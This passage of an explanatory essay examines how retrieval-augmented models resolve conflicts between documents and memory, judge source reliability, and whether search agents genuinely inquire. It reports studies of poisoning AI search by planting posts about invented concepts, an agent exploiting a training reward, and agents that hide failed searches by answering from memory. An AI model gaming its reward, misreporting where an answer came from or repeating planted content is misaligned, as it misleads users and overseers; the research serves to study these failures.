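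which is a straight line. Always following the document scores $2\pi - 1$. Always answering from a memory that is right 70% of the time scores 0.4 whatever the documents are like. The lines cross where 70% of the documents are right, so each policy loses on one side of that point. A developer who knows $\pi$ can choose the better policy each time and never does worse than either.

The GRACE benchmark asks the same question with correct facts from Wikidata, with a crucial fact missing, with a wrong fact in its place, or with right and wrong facts together. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 out of 100 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when the crucial one was wrong. Methods that put memory first avoided most of that loss but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right. *From Context-Aware to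 Conflict-Aware* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about techniques that amplify a document's influence on each word the model generates. These techniques overwrite correct memories when the document is wrong, and no fixed setting works both when the document is wrong and when the memory is wrong.

### Following whichever is more confident

The rule for two possible years compares $r$ with $m$, so it seems natural to use the answer from the more confident source. Wu and colleagues tried a version of this by having the model answer with and without the document, then keeping the answer whose words had the higher average probability. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%. It rose to 75.4% when they compared percentile ranks instead of raw probabilities, though the model then wrongly answered from memory in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

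These probabilities are poorly calibrated, which makes the rule unreliable. If they were calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. GPT-4o's answers from memory had an average probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% of them were right. The gap varied by subject.

| Questions about | Average probability | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 84.7% | 44.5% |
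| Years | 77.3% | 54.0% |
| News | 46.9% | 8.8% |
| Olympic records | 49.8% | 62.8% |

The second row matters for the footbridge. If a model is right only about 55% of the time when it assigns a year 0.8, a source that is right 70% of the time should override it, even though 0.8 is higher than 70%. The same correction would not work for every subject, because the model was underconfident on Olympic records.

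The probability of an answer given the document is also a poor substitute for $r$ because, like an entailment checker's score, it mostly reflects how clearly the document gives the answer. Longpre and colleagues found that an altered passage lowered their model's confidence in 74% of cases on familiar kinds of questions, so confidence doesn't always fall when a passage conflicts with the model's memory.

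A model's first answer may also fail to reflect what it has learned. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined questions about who holds a position. Four open models sometimes preferred an outdated name even though they had learned the newer one, and adding a date before the question produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases. Models may also fail to act on their own accurate judgments. When Kawada and Kellis asked models to check invalid solutions to logic problems, the models often correctly rejected them, but then used the rejected solutions in 93% to 100% of cases when solving the problems themselves.

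Other methods measure how much the document changes the model's probabilities. One of them, AdaCAD, gives the document more weight the more it disagrees with the model's memory. But the size of the disagreement doesn't depend on which one is wrong. Pham Van and Tran confirmed this with Llama-3.1-8B. When the document was wrong, AdaCAD gave it an average weight of 0.375 if the model had the right answer in memory and 0.367 if it didn't. In 267 cases where the document was wrong and the model had the right answer in memory, the model answered incorrectly 19.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD.

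So raw confidence isn't calibrated well enough to settle a conflict by itself. It is still useful, as the improvement in GPT-4o's accuracy shows. A developer who has measured its errors on the relevant kind of question could use it as one input.

### Making trust in the document explicit

Pham Van and Tran propose to keep both answers and have the developer state how far to trust the documents. Their system works in four steps:

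1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the facts in the document. It does this six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and adds a matching hedge.
3. The model reads the question, the document and the notes. It states what the document gives, what it knows itself and how the two are related, and then proposes an answer.
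4. A separate classifier estimates the probability $P$ that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the answers that come from the document and accepts the best candidate only if its probability is above one half.

The adjustment in the last step is

$$\text{logit}\,P' = \text{logit}\,P + \text{logit}\,\pi - \text{logit}\,\pi_0$$

where $\text{logit}\,p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, $\pi_0$ is the share of right documents in the classifier's training data (25%), and $\pi$ is the share the developer expects. Suppose the classifier gives the archive's 1934 a probability of 0.4. If the developer expects 90% of the documents to be right, the formula multiplies the odds by 27, and 1934 rises to about 0.95.

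Much of the improvement came from the notes. On questions that Qwen could answer unaided, it answered correctly 8.2% of the time when it read a wrong document in the ordinary way, and 67.0% of the time when it also had its notes. Across all of GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 27.5. Its advantage disappeared as the share of right documents approached 100%, where following the documents is already the best policy.

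In the tests that varied the mix of documents, the system was given the true share of correct documents, which a developer would have to estimate. It also did less well on unfamiliar material. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered answers, the classifier gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. With Llama, the system beat the methods designed to control conflicts between documents and memory, but it did worse than a method that ignored the document and declined to answer 62% of the questions. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's memory was usually wrong, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

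Telling the model how reliable a source is may not be enough to replace this machinery. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, models still moved toward hints when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 0%.

Doing the arithmetic outside the model avoids this problem, but the result depends on how accurate the reliability figure is. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested Bayesian updating in a system that stores facts for an AI agent. Updating scored 100 when it used each source's true reliability, but only 67.1 when it used the same reliability for every source, which was worse than the 73.5 for keeping the latest claim. A single $\pi$ for the whole collection would likewise treat the council archive and the blog as equally reliable.

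### Reporting the conflict

A model can also tell the user about the disagreement. For the footbridge, it might write that the council archive gives 1934, that its training suggests 1931, and that the archive is the better evidence. The user then knows about the conflict, which they wouldn't if the answer were only "1934", and can look further if the year matters.

Models usually don't mention conflicts between a retrieved document and their memory unless prompted. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five leading models convincing documents with wrong answers to questions in psychology, economics and health. Every model had answered these questions correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, but when given one, they usually adopted its wrong answer. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of the responses mentioned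 a conflict.

In most failures, the model followed the document and gave no sign that it conflicted with what the model had learned. In others, especially with Gemini and Qwen models, the model pointed out the conflict but still adopted the wrong answer. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which many products hide, than in their explanation to the user. All five models were more likely to keep the right answer when they flagged the conflict, but this doesn't show that flagging it was the cause.

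Luo and colleagues then embedded the false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high. No model became consistently more cautious as the risks increased.

Reporting both answers doesn't help an agent that has to enter one year in a form. It can also make a settled matter look open, because "the archive gives 1934, but my training suggests 1931" sounds like a dispute between two sources, even if the model's memory is only a faint copy of the newspaper article. The user can inspect the archive entry but not the model's memory. The model should therefore say which answer is better supported and why, which still requires it to weigh the evidence.

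When a retrieved document contradicts the model's memory, reporting the disagreement is the best default for questions about the world if the memory is strong and nobody has vetted the source. Following the document is better when the user asks about its contents, when the subject is newer than the model's training, or when the developer has good reason to trust the collection. Choosing whichever answer has higher confidence is the weakest of the three policies unless someone has checked how often the model is right when it is confident on that kind of question.

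## Judging how reliable the retrieved sources are

A model that relies only on the retrieved sources still has to choose between the archive's 1934 and the 1931 in the newspaper and the blog. The choice depends on who was in a position to know the year and who only repeated it, not on how closely a passage fits the question or how clearly it gives the year.

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that every hearer should monitor a speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, and that anyone who believes people without doing so is gullible. Much of this monitoring is automatic, as when we notice that someone hesitates. A retrieved passage offers far fewer signs, because we can't observe the writer, and a page written to deceive can read as well as an honest one.

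Non-reductionists hold that hearers may trust speakers by default, but Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that this doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other. You may start with a right to believe each of them, but you can't be justified in believing both, so you need to learn something about the speakers. In one of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. You seem justified in believing the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

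Goldman asks how a novice who can't judge the subject directly could reasonably choose between two experts. He lists five kinds of evidence, all of which have counterparts for retrieved documents.

| Kind of evidence | Invented example for the footbridge | Would an ordinary search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments each side gives | A historian explains that work on the bridge began in 1931 | Sometimes |
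| Agreement from other experts | The blogger also gives 1931 | Yes, but perhaps not that the blogger copied |
| Other people's appraisals, including credentials | Historians regard council registers as good evidence for dates | Rarely, though the model may have learned it in training |
| Interests and biases | The newspaper's owner had promised readers a bridge by 1931 | Rarely |
| Track record | The newspaper got other opening dates wrong | Almost never |

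Novices often can't check an expert's arguments, but they may be able to see which expert answers the other's. The historian in the table can explain where 1931 came from, while the reporter never addresses 1934. Goldman considers such answers a fair but not conclusive sign of greater expertise. He has less confidence in quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Fluent writing is an even weaker sign on the web, where anyone can get a language model to produce it.

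### When two documents count as one

A view doesn't always become more credible when more experts hold it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand such followers don't make the guru's opinion more credible. Likewise, a rumor doesn't become more credible when you hear it from a fourth person who accepted it as uncritically as the first three.

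The footbridge documents show how much this matters. Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1934, with even odds at the start. The newspaper and the blog are each right 80% of the time, so each favors 1931 by 4 to 1. The archive is right 95% of the time and favors 1934 by 19 to 1. If all three are independent,

$$P(1931) = \frac{4 \times 4}{4 \times 4 + 19} \approx 0.46$$

But the blogger copied the newspaper, and would have given 1931 whether or not it was right. The blog post therefore adds nothing, and the correct figure is

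$$P(1931) = \frac{4}{4 + 19} \approx 0.17$$

The better answer is 1934 either way, but a system that treats the documents as independent will rate 1931 and 1934 as nearly equally likely. If a second blogger copies the article, the same system will give 1931 a probability of 77% and answer with the wrong year, even though only the reporter has looked into the matter.

Barnett's general test is whether someone could have predicted the agreement. If two thinkers, or twenty, were certain to reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of them believing it alone. In most real cases, agreement is only partly predictable. Suppose there is an even chance that the blogger copied the newspaper, and otherwise the blogger did separate research that is right 80% of the time. The blog then agrees with the newspaper 90% of the time when the newspaper is right and 60% when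 it is wrong. The blog's likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, and the probability of 1931 is 24%.

Goldman's argument relies on the principle that wholly dependent opinions count only once. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not true in general. A copy can carry some weight if the copier is selective. A blogger who reprints old newspaper dates, but leaves out any that look wrong, will repeat true dates more often than false ones. So we need to know both whether one document came from another and whether the second writer would have caught a mistake.

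Even professionals can find it hard to tell when one source depends on another. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) of ProPublica describes fearing that a story had missed something major. The fear came from a feedback loop between a real company's fictional website and an AI-assisted search engine's answers. Anyone who checks such a website against an AI answer that draws on it is counting one source twice.

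### Which sources models favor

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether language models take the source into account when two documents conflict. They used 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. To keep the models from relying on memorized facts, they took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. The sources were also fictional, such as a civil registry or a newspaper in an invented town.

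Each model saw the two descriptions as tables and had to choose between the two versions of the detail. The researchers compared its choice with and without source labels. Let $C$ be the prompt without labels, and $C'$ the same prompt with table A credited to source $x$ and table B to source $y$. The preference for $x$ over $y$ is

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Suppose a model gives 1934 a probability of 0.5 when neither table has a source. If that rises to 0.6 when 1934 is labeled as coming from an archive and 1931 from a blogger, the preference for the archive is 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes any bias the model already had toward one of the answers. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favor a particular position.

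All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. Overall, they preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

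The researchers then asked the models which of two sources was more credible, with no conflict between the sources to resolve. They compared these stated preferences with the models' behavior in 195 cases (15 contrasts for each of the 13 models). In 139 cases the stated preference was in the same direction as the behavior but stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to choose an answer. A developer therefore can't find out how a model will treat a source just by asking the model.

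### Repetition

The same models lost their preference for government sources when a weaker source appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media in three ways and measured how far the preference shifted from its level with one source on each side.

| Social media side | Average change | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
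| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |

A second user who independently reports the same thing is additional evidence, so some of the change in the top row may be reasonable. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the models barely reacted. When one user's table appeared twice, they reacted almost as strongly as they did to two users with a table each. The models were evidently responding to how often the text appeared rather than how many people vouched for it. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the models' original order.

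Training worked better. The researchers took one small model, Gemma-3-4B, and kept an unchanged copy as a teacher. The version in training, the student, saw each conflict both with and without a repeated table, and learned to give the probabilities that the teacher gave without repetition. With $f_t$ for the teacher, $f_s$ for the student, $C'_U$ for the prompt without repetition and $C'_R$ for the one with it, the quantity to minimize was

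$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U) \,\|\, f_s(C'_U)\big) + 0.8\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U) \,\|\, f_s(C'_R)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second penalizes it for changing its answer because of a repeated table.

Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between government and social media sources. The training had used only newspapers and named people, so its effect carried over to new kinds of source. But the student model learns to be consistent with its teacher, which may favor the wrong source or favor the right one too weakly. Before training, Gemma-3-4B preferred government to social media by only 3.4 points.

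The experiment is also simpler than real retrieval. The repeated tables were exact copies, which software could have deleted, while a blogger who repeats a newspaper's claim usually rewords it. The models also had to choose an answer without first reasoning in writing. Newer models that reason at length might notice that two passages share an origin.

### Building reliability into the system

Developers can also adjust for reliability before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

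$$\text{score}(q, d) = \text{sim}(q, d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

They set the weights by hand, with 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Suppose the newspaper article and the blog post each have a similarity of 0.85 to the question about the footbridge, and the archive entry has 0.75. The weighted scores are about 0.64, 0.43 and 0.68, so the archive entry moves from last place to first.

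On 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the queries. This is a modest result given that the misleading documents were correctly labeled as user-generated or AI-generated text, which the method penalizes. Someone who labeled false text as a government report would avoid the penalty. Like the 2020 formula, this formula also scores each document separately, so three newspapers that print the same agency story would each receive the full 0.75.

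Another approach is to train the model to decline questions it has no sound basis for answering. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) sorts training questions by whether the model already knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it. The model learns to answer "I don't know" only when neither is true. For those questions, the training rejects even the correct answer, because the model could only have guessed it. On a combined score for answering and abstaining well, the method reached 0.545 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.465 for the next-best method, and 0.604 compared with 0.524 with Llama 3.1 8B. However, the Qwen version answered 59% of the questions it should have declined.

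Shin and colleagues count passages as reliable if they contain the right answer, regardless of who wrote them. An answer key shows which passages do during training, but there is no key when the model is in use, and an article that wrongly gives a date as 1931 may look just like one that correctly gives 1934. This training can teach a model to notice when its passages don't address the question, but it helps little when a passage addresses the question and is false.

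### Curated collections and the open web

An institution can avoid much of the problem by restricting the model to documents its own editors have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers.

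The reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the curated ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag a curated article only as outdated. Of the 110 objections to web pages, 87 were about trust. Reviewers often complained that a page was partisan or an opinion piece. Usually only one reviewer judged each source, so another might have disagreed.

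Answers based on the curated collection addressed the question in only 48.5% of the evaluations, compared with 91.5% for the web, mostly because the old articles didn't cover recent events. In most of the remaining evaluations, the answer included a statement that the model lacked the material. The answers that did address the question were about as accurate as those from the web, and reviewers were more likely to consider them publishable with minor edits (87% against 72%).

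Web answers with a flagged source read about as well and addressed the question about as often as the others, so a user couldn't have picked them out by their style. Listing trusted sites in the prompt raised their share of citations from 12% to only 21%. Small technical changes could matter more. The service's web search never cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. The same model cited it 50 times when the researchers used a nearly identical prompt but a different output format, and it did so again when they removed the list of trusted sites.

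### A made-up concept

In October 2026, Search Engine Journal published a report titled *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026). Its details match an experiment in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten AI search products. Four were aimed at the English-language web (ChatGPT, Grok, Google AI and Perplexity) and six at the Chinese-language web.

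The researchers first collected 17,211 citations from these products to see which sites each one favored. Many of the favored sites publish posts from the public. The researchers tried 22 publishing platforms and found it fairly easy to open an account and post on 15 of them. They then wrote articles on an invented concept, a matter of opinion and an invented product, and posted one on each topic to nine platforms. Each article contained markers, meaning phrases or figures that had appeared nowhere else. For the next seven days, the researchers asked all ten products questions about the topics.

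Eight of the ten products cited the articles on the invented concept within the week. Once a product had cited one, 62.9% of its later answers on the concept also did so, and 32.2% contained a marker. For each of the other topics, only three products cited the articles. Across all topics and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited the articles and 7.5% contained a marker. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, there was some uptake for nine.

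In all five matched comparisons, a single article on a site that the products often cited surfaced before its counterpart on a site they seldom cited. The most successful of the seldom-cited sites needed 20 posts before any appeared, and none of the 40 posts on a self-hosted blog appeared within a week. So the products distinguish between sources, but they often favor sites where almost anyone can post.

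The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a fictitious research technique. Within half an hour the firm had put 13 posts on five platforms, and within another hour the Chinese product Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. All 13 posts came from one client's invention, so anyone who counted them as separate sources would overestimate the support for the technique.

Citing such a page can be reasonable. If the only pages about a term are a few new posts, a careful answer could cite them and add that no independent source confirms them. Liu and colleagues counted citations and markers but didn't measure whether the answers endorsed the claims. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) looked for warnings in answers about data voids, which are topics on which little or nothing reliable exists online, such as a supplement with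 a newly invented name. They published one page for each of 56 such topics and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page turned up in 31% of the test conditions. When a model cited or used the planted content, the answer included a warning only 26.8% of the time. Skeptical questions from the user made little difference. If warnings are a sign of Fricker's monitoring, these systems usually either didn't monitor the source or didn't report the result to the user.

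### Whether following signs of authority is assessing reliability

A model that ranks the council archive above a blog may only be relying on testimony about sources, rather than judging their reliability itself. It hasn't checked whether council archives get dates right. The ranking may come from people who wrote that official records are dependable, or from a developer who assigned the archive a weight of 0.90. Even the label "council archive" is testimony, since it was attached by whoever runs the website or prepares the documents.

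People depend on such testimony too. A historian learned from teachers that council registers are usually accurate, and Goldman counts credentials and other experts' ratings as legitimate evidence. If relying on what others say about a source ruled out assessing it, hardly anyone would assess sources. Assessment depends on whether the hearer treats a sign of authority as evidence that could prove misleading.

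Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone mislabeled the archive entry, in which case it is right only half the time. Its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 90.5%, and the probability of 1931 rises from 17% to 30%. A system that assesses reliability, rather than just deferring to the label, should make this kind of adjustment. It should also trust the entry less if it finds a defeater, such as a note that the clerk wrote the entry from memory.

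The evidence from open models is mixed. Their preference for institutions is a sensible starting point, especially since the sources in the experiment were invented and had no track record. But copying is a defeater for apparent agreement between sources, and the models counted copies as new support. That is hard to reconcile with the third premise of the argument for evidence-based assertion, which requires a system to respond to defeaters. Schuster and colleagues didn't test whether a model stops trusting a particular registry after learning that its staff are careless.

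Checking a source's track record is a way to judge its reliability without taking anyone's word for it. Someone could look up ten other opening dates in the same newspaper and compare them with contracts, photographs and council minutes. If the newspaper got four of them wrong, it would deserve less trust about the footbridge, whatever its circulation. A model can't do this with only three passages about the bridge. It would also have to search for evidence about the newspaper.

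## Whether search agents carry out genuine inquiry

A search agent can look for evidence about the newspaper's reliability because it chooses its own searches. An agent might read the article that gives 1931, check other opening dates the newspaper reported, find several mistakes, and then look for an official record of the bridge. A historian who did the same would be inquiring into when the bridge opened.

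A claim can rest on good evidence even if the person who makes it hasn't inquired, for example if an archivist hands the historian the clerk's entry before she asks. But inquiry matters to the third premise of the argument for evidence-based assertion, which requires a system to respond to reliability and defeaters. A system that inquires would look for defeaters, rather than respond only to those that happen to be in the material it receives.

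### What inquiry requires

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, describes a detective and a trash collector who pick up the same items at a crime scene. Only the detective is inquiring, because only the detective collects the items to find out who committed the crime. For Friedman, an inquirer has a question on their research agenda, aims to settle it, and is at least minimally sensitive to information that bears on it.

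Friedman draws on a psychological account in which people first judge whether they are likely to have an answer in memory, and try to work it out only if they decide they don't. On this account, a model that answers 1931 without searching hasn't begun to inquire. Friedman adds that people who know an answer ought not to inquire into the question, because they would be treating a closed question as open. *Inquiry*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers, accepts most of Friedman's view but denies that inquiring into something one has settled is always a mistake. The dispute matters little for a model that remembers 1931, because that answer is false and nobody can know a falsehood. A norm for people who know the answer therefore doesn't forbid the model to look it up.

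The same behavior can be inquiry in one case and pretense in another. In Friedman's *Inquiry and Belief* (2017), the fictional detective Inspector Morse investigates a doctor's murder. In one version he doesn't know who did it. In another he is the murderer, and he questions witnesses only to avoid suspicion. An observer who watched him all day couldn't tell which version this was. But the guilty Morse would presumably act differently if a witness had seen the killer's face, so knowing what he would do in other circumstances helps tell the two versions apart. Similarly, a researcher can learn more about whether a search agent is inquiring by varying what it finds over a series of searches than by observing one successful search.

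Haack (2016), in *Serious Philosophy*, is more concerned with honesty. A genuine inquirer seeks out all the available relevant evidence, assesses it fairly, and gives up a conclusion that turns out to be mistaken. Haack contrasts this with two kinds of pretense. People engaged in sham reasoning, Charles Peirce's term, look for reasons to support a conclusion they are already committed to and won't give up. People engaged in what Haack calls fake reasoning also argue for a conclusion fixed in advance, but they don't care whether it is true and expect to benefit from defending it.

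Together, these accounts suggest four marks of inquiry that a researcher could test for:

1. The question guides the search.
2. What the agent finds changes what it does next.
3. The agent looks for contrary evidence, which can change its answer.
4. The agent stops when it has settled the question, or reports that the question is still open.

These marks don't define inquiry. A person who never looks for contrary evidence may still be inquiring, though badly, and Haack thinks honesty and effort come in degrees. A system could also show all four marks without being curious about anything.

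### How a search agent divides the work

The simplest search agents use one model in a loop. Search-R1, one of the small agents in the earlier citation experiments, writes some reasoning and a query, receives search results, and repeats these steps until it writes an answer.

Larger systems, which companies often call deep research, divide the work among several agents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems that held the top three places on a public leaderboard in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They describe these roles:

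- A planner turns the user's request into an outline. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator does this before anyone has searched the web.
- A searcher compresses the pages that a search engine returns into summaries or snippets.
- A researcher combines these into notes with citations.
- An orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report a chapter at a time.

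For the footbridge, the planner might list the year it opened and the reason it was built as topics. A searcher would summarize the newspaper article, and a researcher would note "opened 1931 (newspaper)". The orchestrator would then write the sentence the user reads, possibly without ever seeing the article.

Search agents often use models of different quality for different roles. AI-Q uses a leading model for planning and final writing, and a small open one for research. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano to summarize pages, GPT-5 mini to draft chapters and GPT-5 to direct the work. In both, a stronger model works from a weaker model's notes, much as an expert might write a report from a trainee's notes.

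### From the question to the next search

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng et al., 2025) measured how well the steps in such a loop fit together in small agents trained with rewards for correct final answers. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each query was a reasonable response to the reasoning before it, and whether the reasoning after each search used the results. The researchers also checked whether the final answer appeared in the reasoning just before it. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page.

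| Agent | Correct answers | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses results | Answer appears in final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for correct format | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

Search-R1's queries usually followed from its reasoning, 93.5% of the time on the simpler Natural Questions. This supports the first mark, but the judge compared each query with the agent's own reasoning, not with the user's question, so an agent that had drifted from the footbridge to the ferry could still score well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that all the agents did well on this measure, but DeSA scored only 25.6%.

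There is less evidence that search agents show the second mark of genuine inquiry. Search-R1's reasoning used the results of its last search only 56.4% of the time. The version also rewarded for correct formatting often went straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing the results. Yet all four agents answered between 40% and 44% of the questions correctly, so accuracy is a poor guide to how an agent reached its answers. Haack makes a similar point about people, who can happen to reach a true conclusion through sham reasoning.

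The agents may have used what they found despite the low scores, because the search results are in the prompt and the network can use them without writing anything about them. A model that answered the same questions directly, with no search, was right only 18.3% of the time, so the results probably helped. A stricter test would replace a search result with a different one and record whether the next query changed. For example, if an agent reads that the clerk filled in the register from memory, it should look for another record of the opening.

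Model quality also affects whether findings change an agent's next step. Rao and colleagues found that some of GPT-5-nano's answers still contained invented links after as many as 14 rounds of correction, unlike those of the larger models they tested.

Training can make agents use their search results more. In a method called VERITAS, Zhou and colleagues gave Search-R1 two small rewards in addition to the one for a correct answer:

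$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{uses results}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer matches reasoning}}$$

Averaged over seven sets of questions, the share of reasoning that used the search results rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.5%. The researchers introduced the rewards only after the agent had trained on correct answers for a while. In a version with only the reward for using results, applying it from the start instead raised the share of reasoning that used the results from 69.7% to 76.6% but lowered correct answers from 44.7% to 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues think the agent had learned to exploit the reward. If so, an agent trained on a measure of inquiry can improve on that measure without getting better at inquiry.

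### Contrary evidence

An agent that searches for "Marren footbridge opened 1931" will mostly find pages that agree with the newspaper. It would do better to search for the council's records or the newspaper's mistakes. The notes that MS-Agent's agents write include a field for contradicting evidence, evidently to address this problem. However, an agent can fill in that field with whatever it has already read, so a completed field doesn't by itself show that the agent searched for contradicting evidence.

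Researchers could test this with the footbridge documents. They would let the agent find the newspaper article and the blog post first, and record whether it then looked for an older or official source. They could also vary whether the archive entry agreed with the newspaper, to see whether the final answer followed the evidence.

Contrary evidence can change what many models write. In the experiments on knowledge conflicts, leading models usually gave up a memorized answer when a single document contradicted it. They therefore differ from sham reasoners, who won't give up their conclusions. Their usual fault is changing their answers on weak evidence. Sham reasoning is a closer comparison for a system that drafts an answer from memory and then searches only for pages that support it, although such a system has no stake in the answer.

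### When the search stops

Suppose an agent stops as soon as two pages agree. If it reads the newspaper article and the blogger's copy of it, then with the earlier invented figures it will be right 80% of the time, the same as with the article alone. If it had also opened the archive entry and accepted that entry's answer, it would have been right 95% of the time. A careful inquirer would ask whether the second page provides new evidence before counting the question as settled.

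The format-rewarded version of Search-R1 had a different problem. Zhou and colleagues found that it tended to keep searching until it reached the maximum number of turns, whether or not it had found the answer, and then had to give one.

Limits don't by themselves rule out inquiry. People also work to deadlines, and Friedman (2020) points out in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* that many everyday inquiries are urgent, such as looking for your keys before you leave the house. Someone who wants to answer a question ought to do what is necessary to answer it, which often means ignoring other things they could learn. An agent that skips a page on the town's fish market to look for the council register is doing what a good inquirer should.

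How the agent responds if it runs out of time matters more. A person can stop and admit that the question is still open. AI-Q's orchestrator is instructed to fall back on a best-effort analysis when its search tools return too little. This is compatible with inquiry if the report identifies which parts the evidence didn't settle. If the agent instead fills the gap from memory and writes "1931" as though it had found the year, it hides that its search failed.

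### Whether more searching gives better support

A person who spends longer on a question should normally end up with better evidence for the answer. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested whether the citations in agents' reports improve with more searching. It first compared 14 models, each of which wrote cited reports on research questions. Software checked whether the links worked, and a language model judged whether each cited page was on topic and supported the facts in the sentence citing it.

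More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, between 81% and 96% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions, for two of the models.

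| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant more than 92% of the time at every depth. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models became overloaded and mixed up facts from different sources.

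The true levels of support may be higher than these figures. The judge of relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't give a limit for the judge of factual support, but if it was given the same extract, it would have rejected any claim whose evidence came later on the page. When unsure, it also counted a claim as unsupported. A citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it, so the model's own inference could count as a citation error.

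Such problems could also explain part of the fall. An agent that reads more may cite details that appear late in long documents, which a judge that sees only a shortened page would miss. But truncation would have to affect GPT-5.4 far more than Claude Opus 4.6 to explain the whole pattern. The figures for two tool calls may also be imprecise, because a report based on so little searching probably contains few citations.

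The experiment measured whether the cited pages supported each claim, not whether the reports reached better answers, so the results don't show that searching more makes an agent's conclusions worse. An agent with 150 calls might find the archive entry, correct the year to 1934, and then cite sources badly in a long account of the bridge's history. It would have made progress on the question while giving the user less reliable evidence for each sentence.

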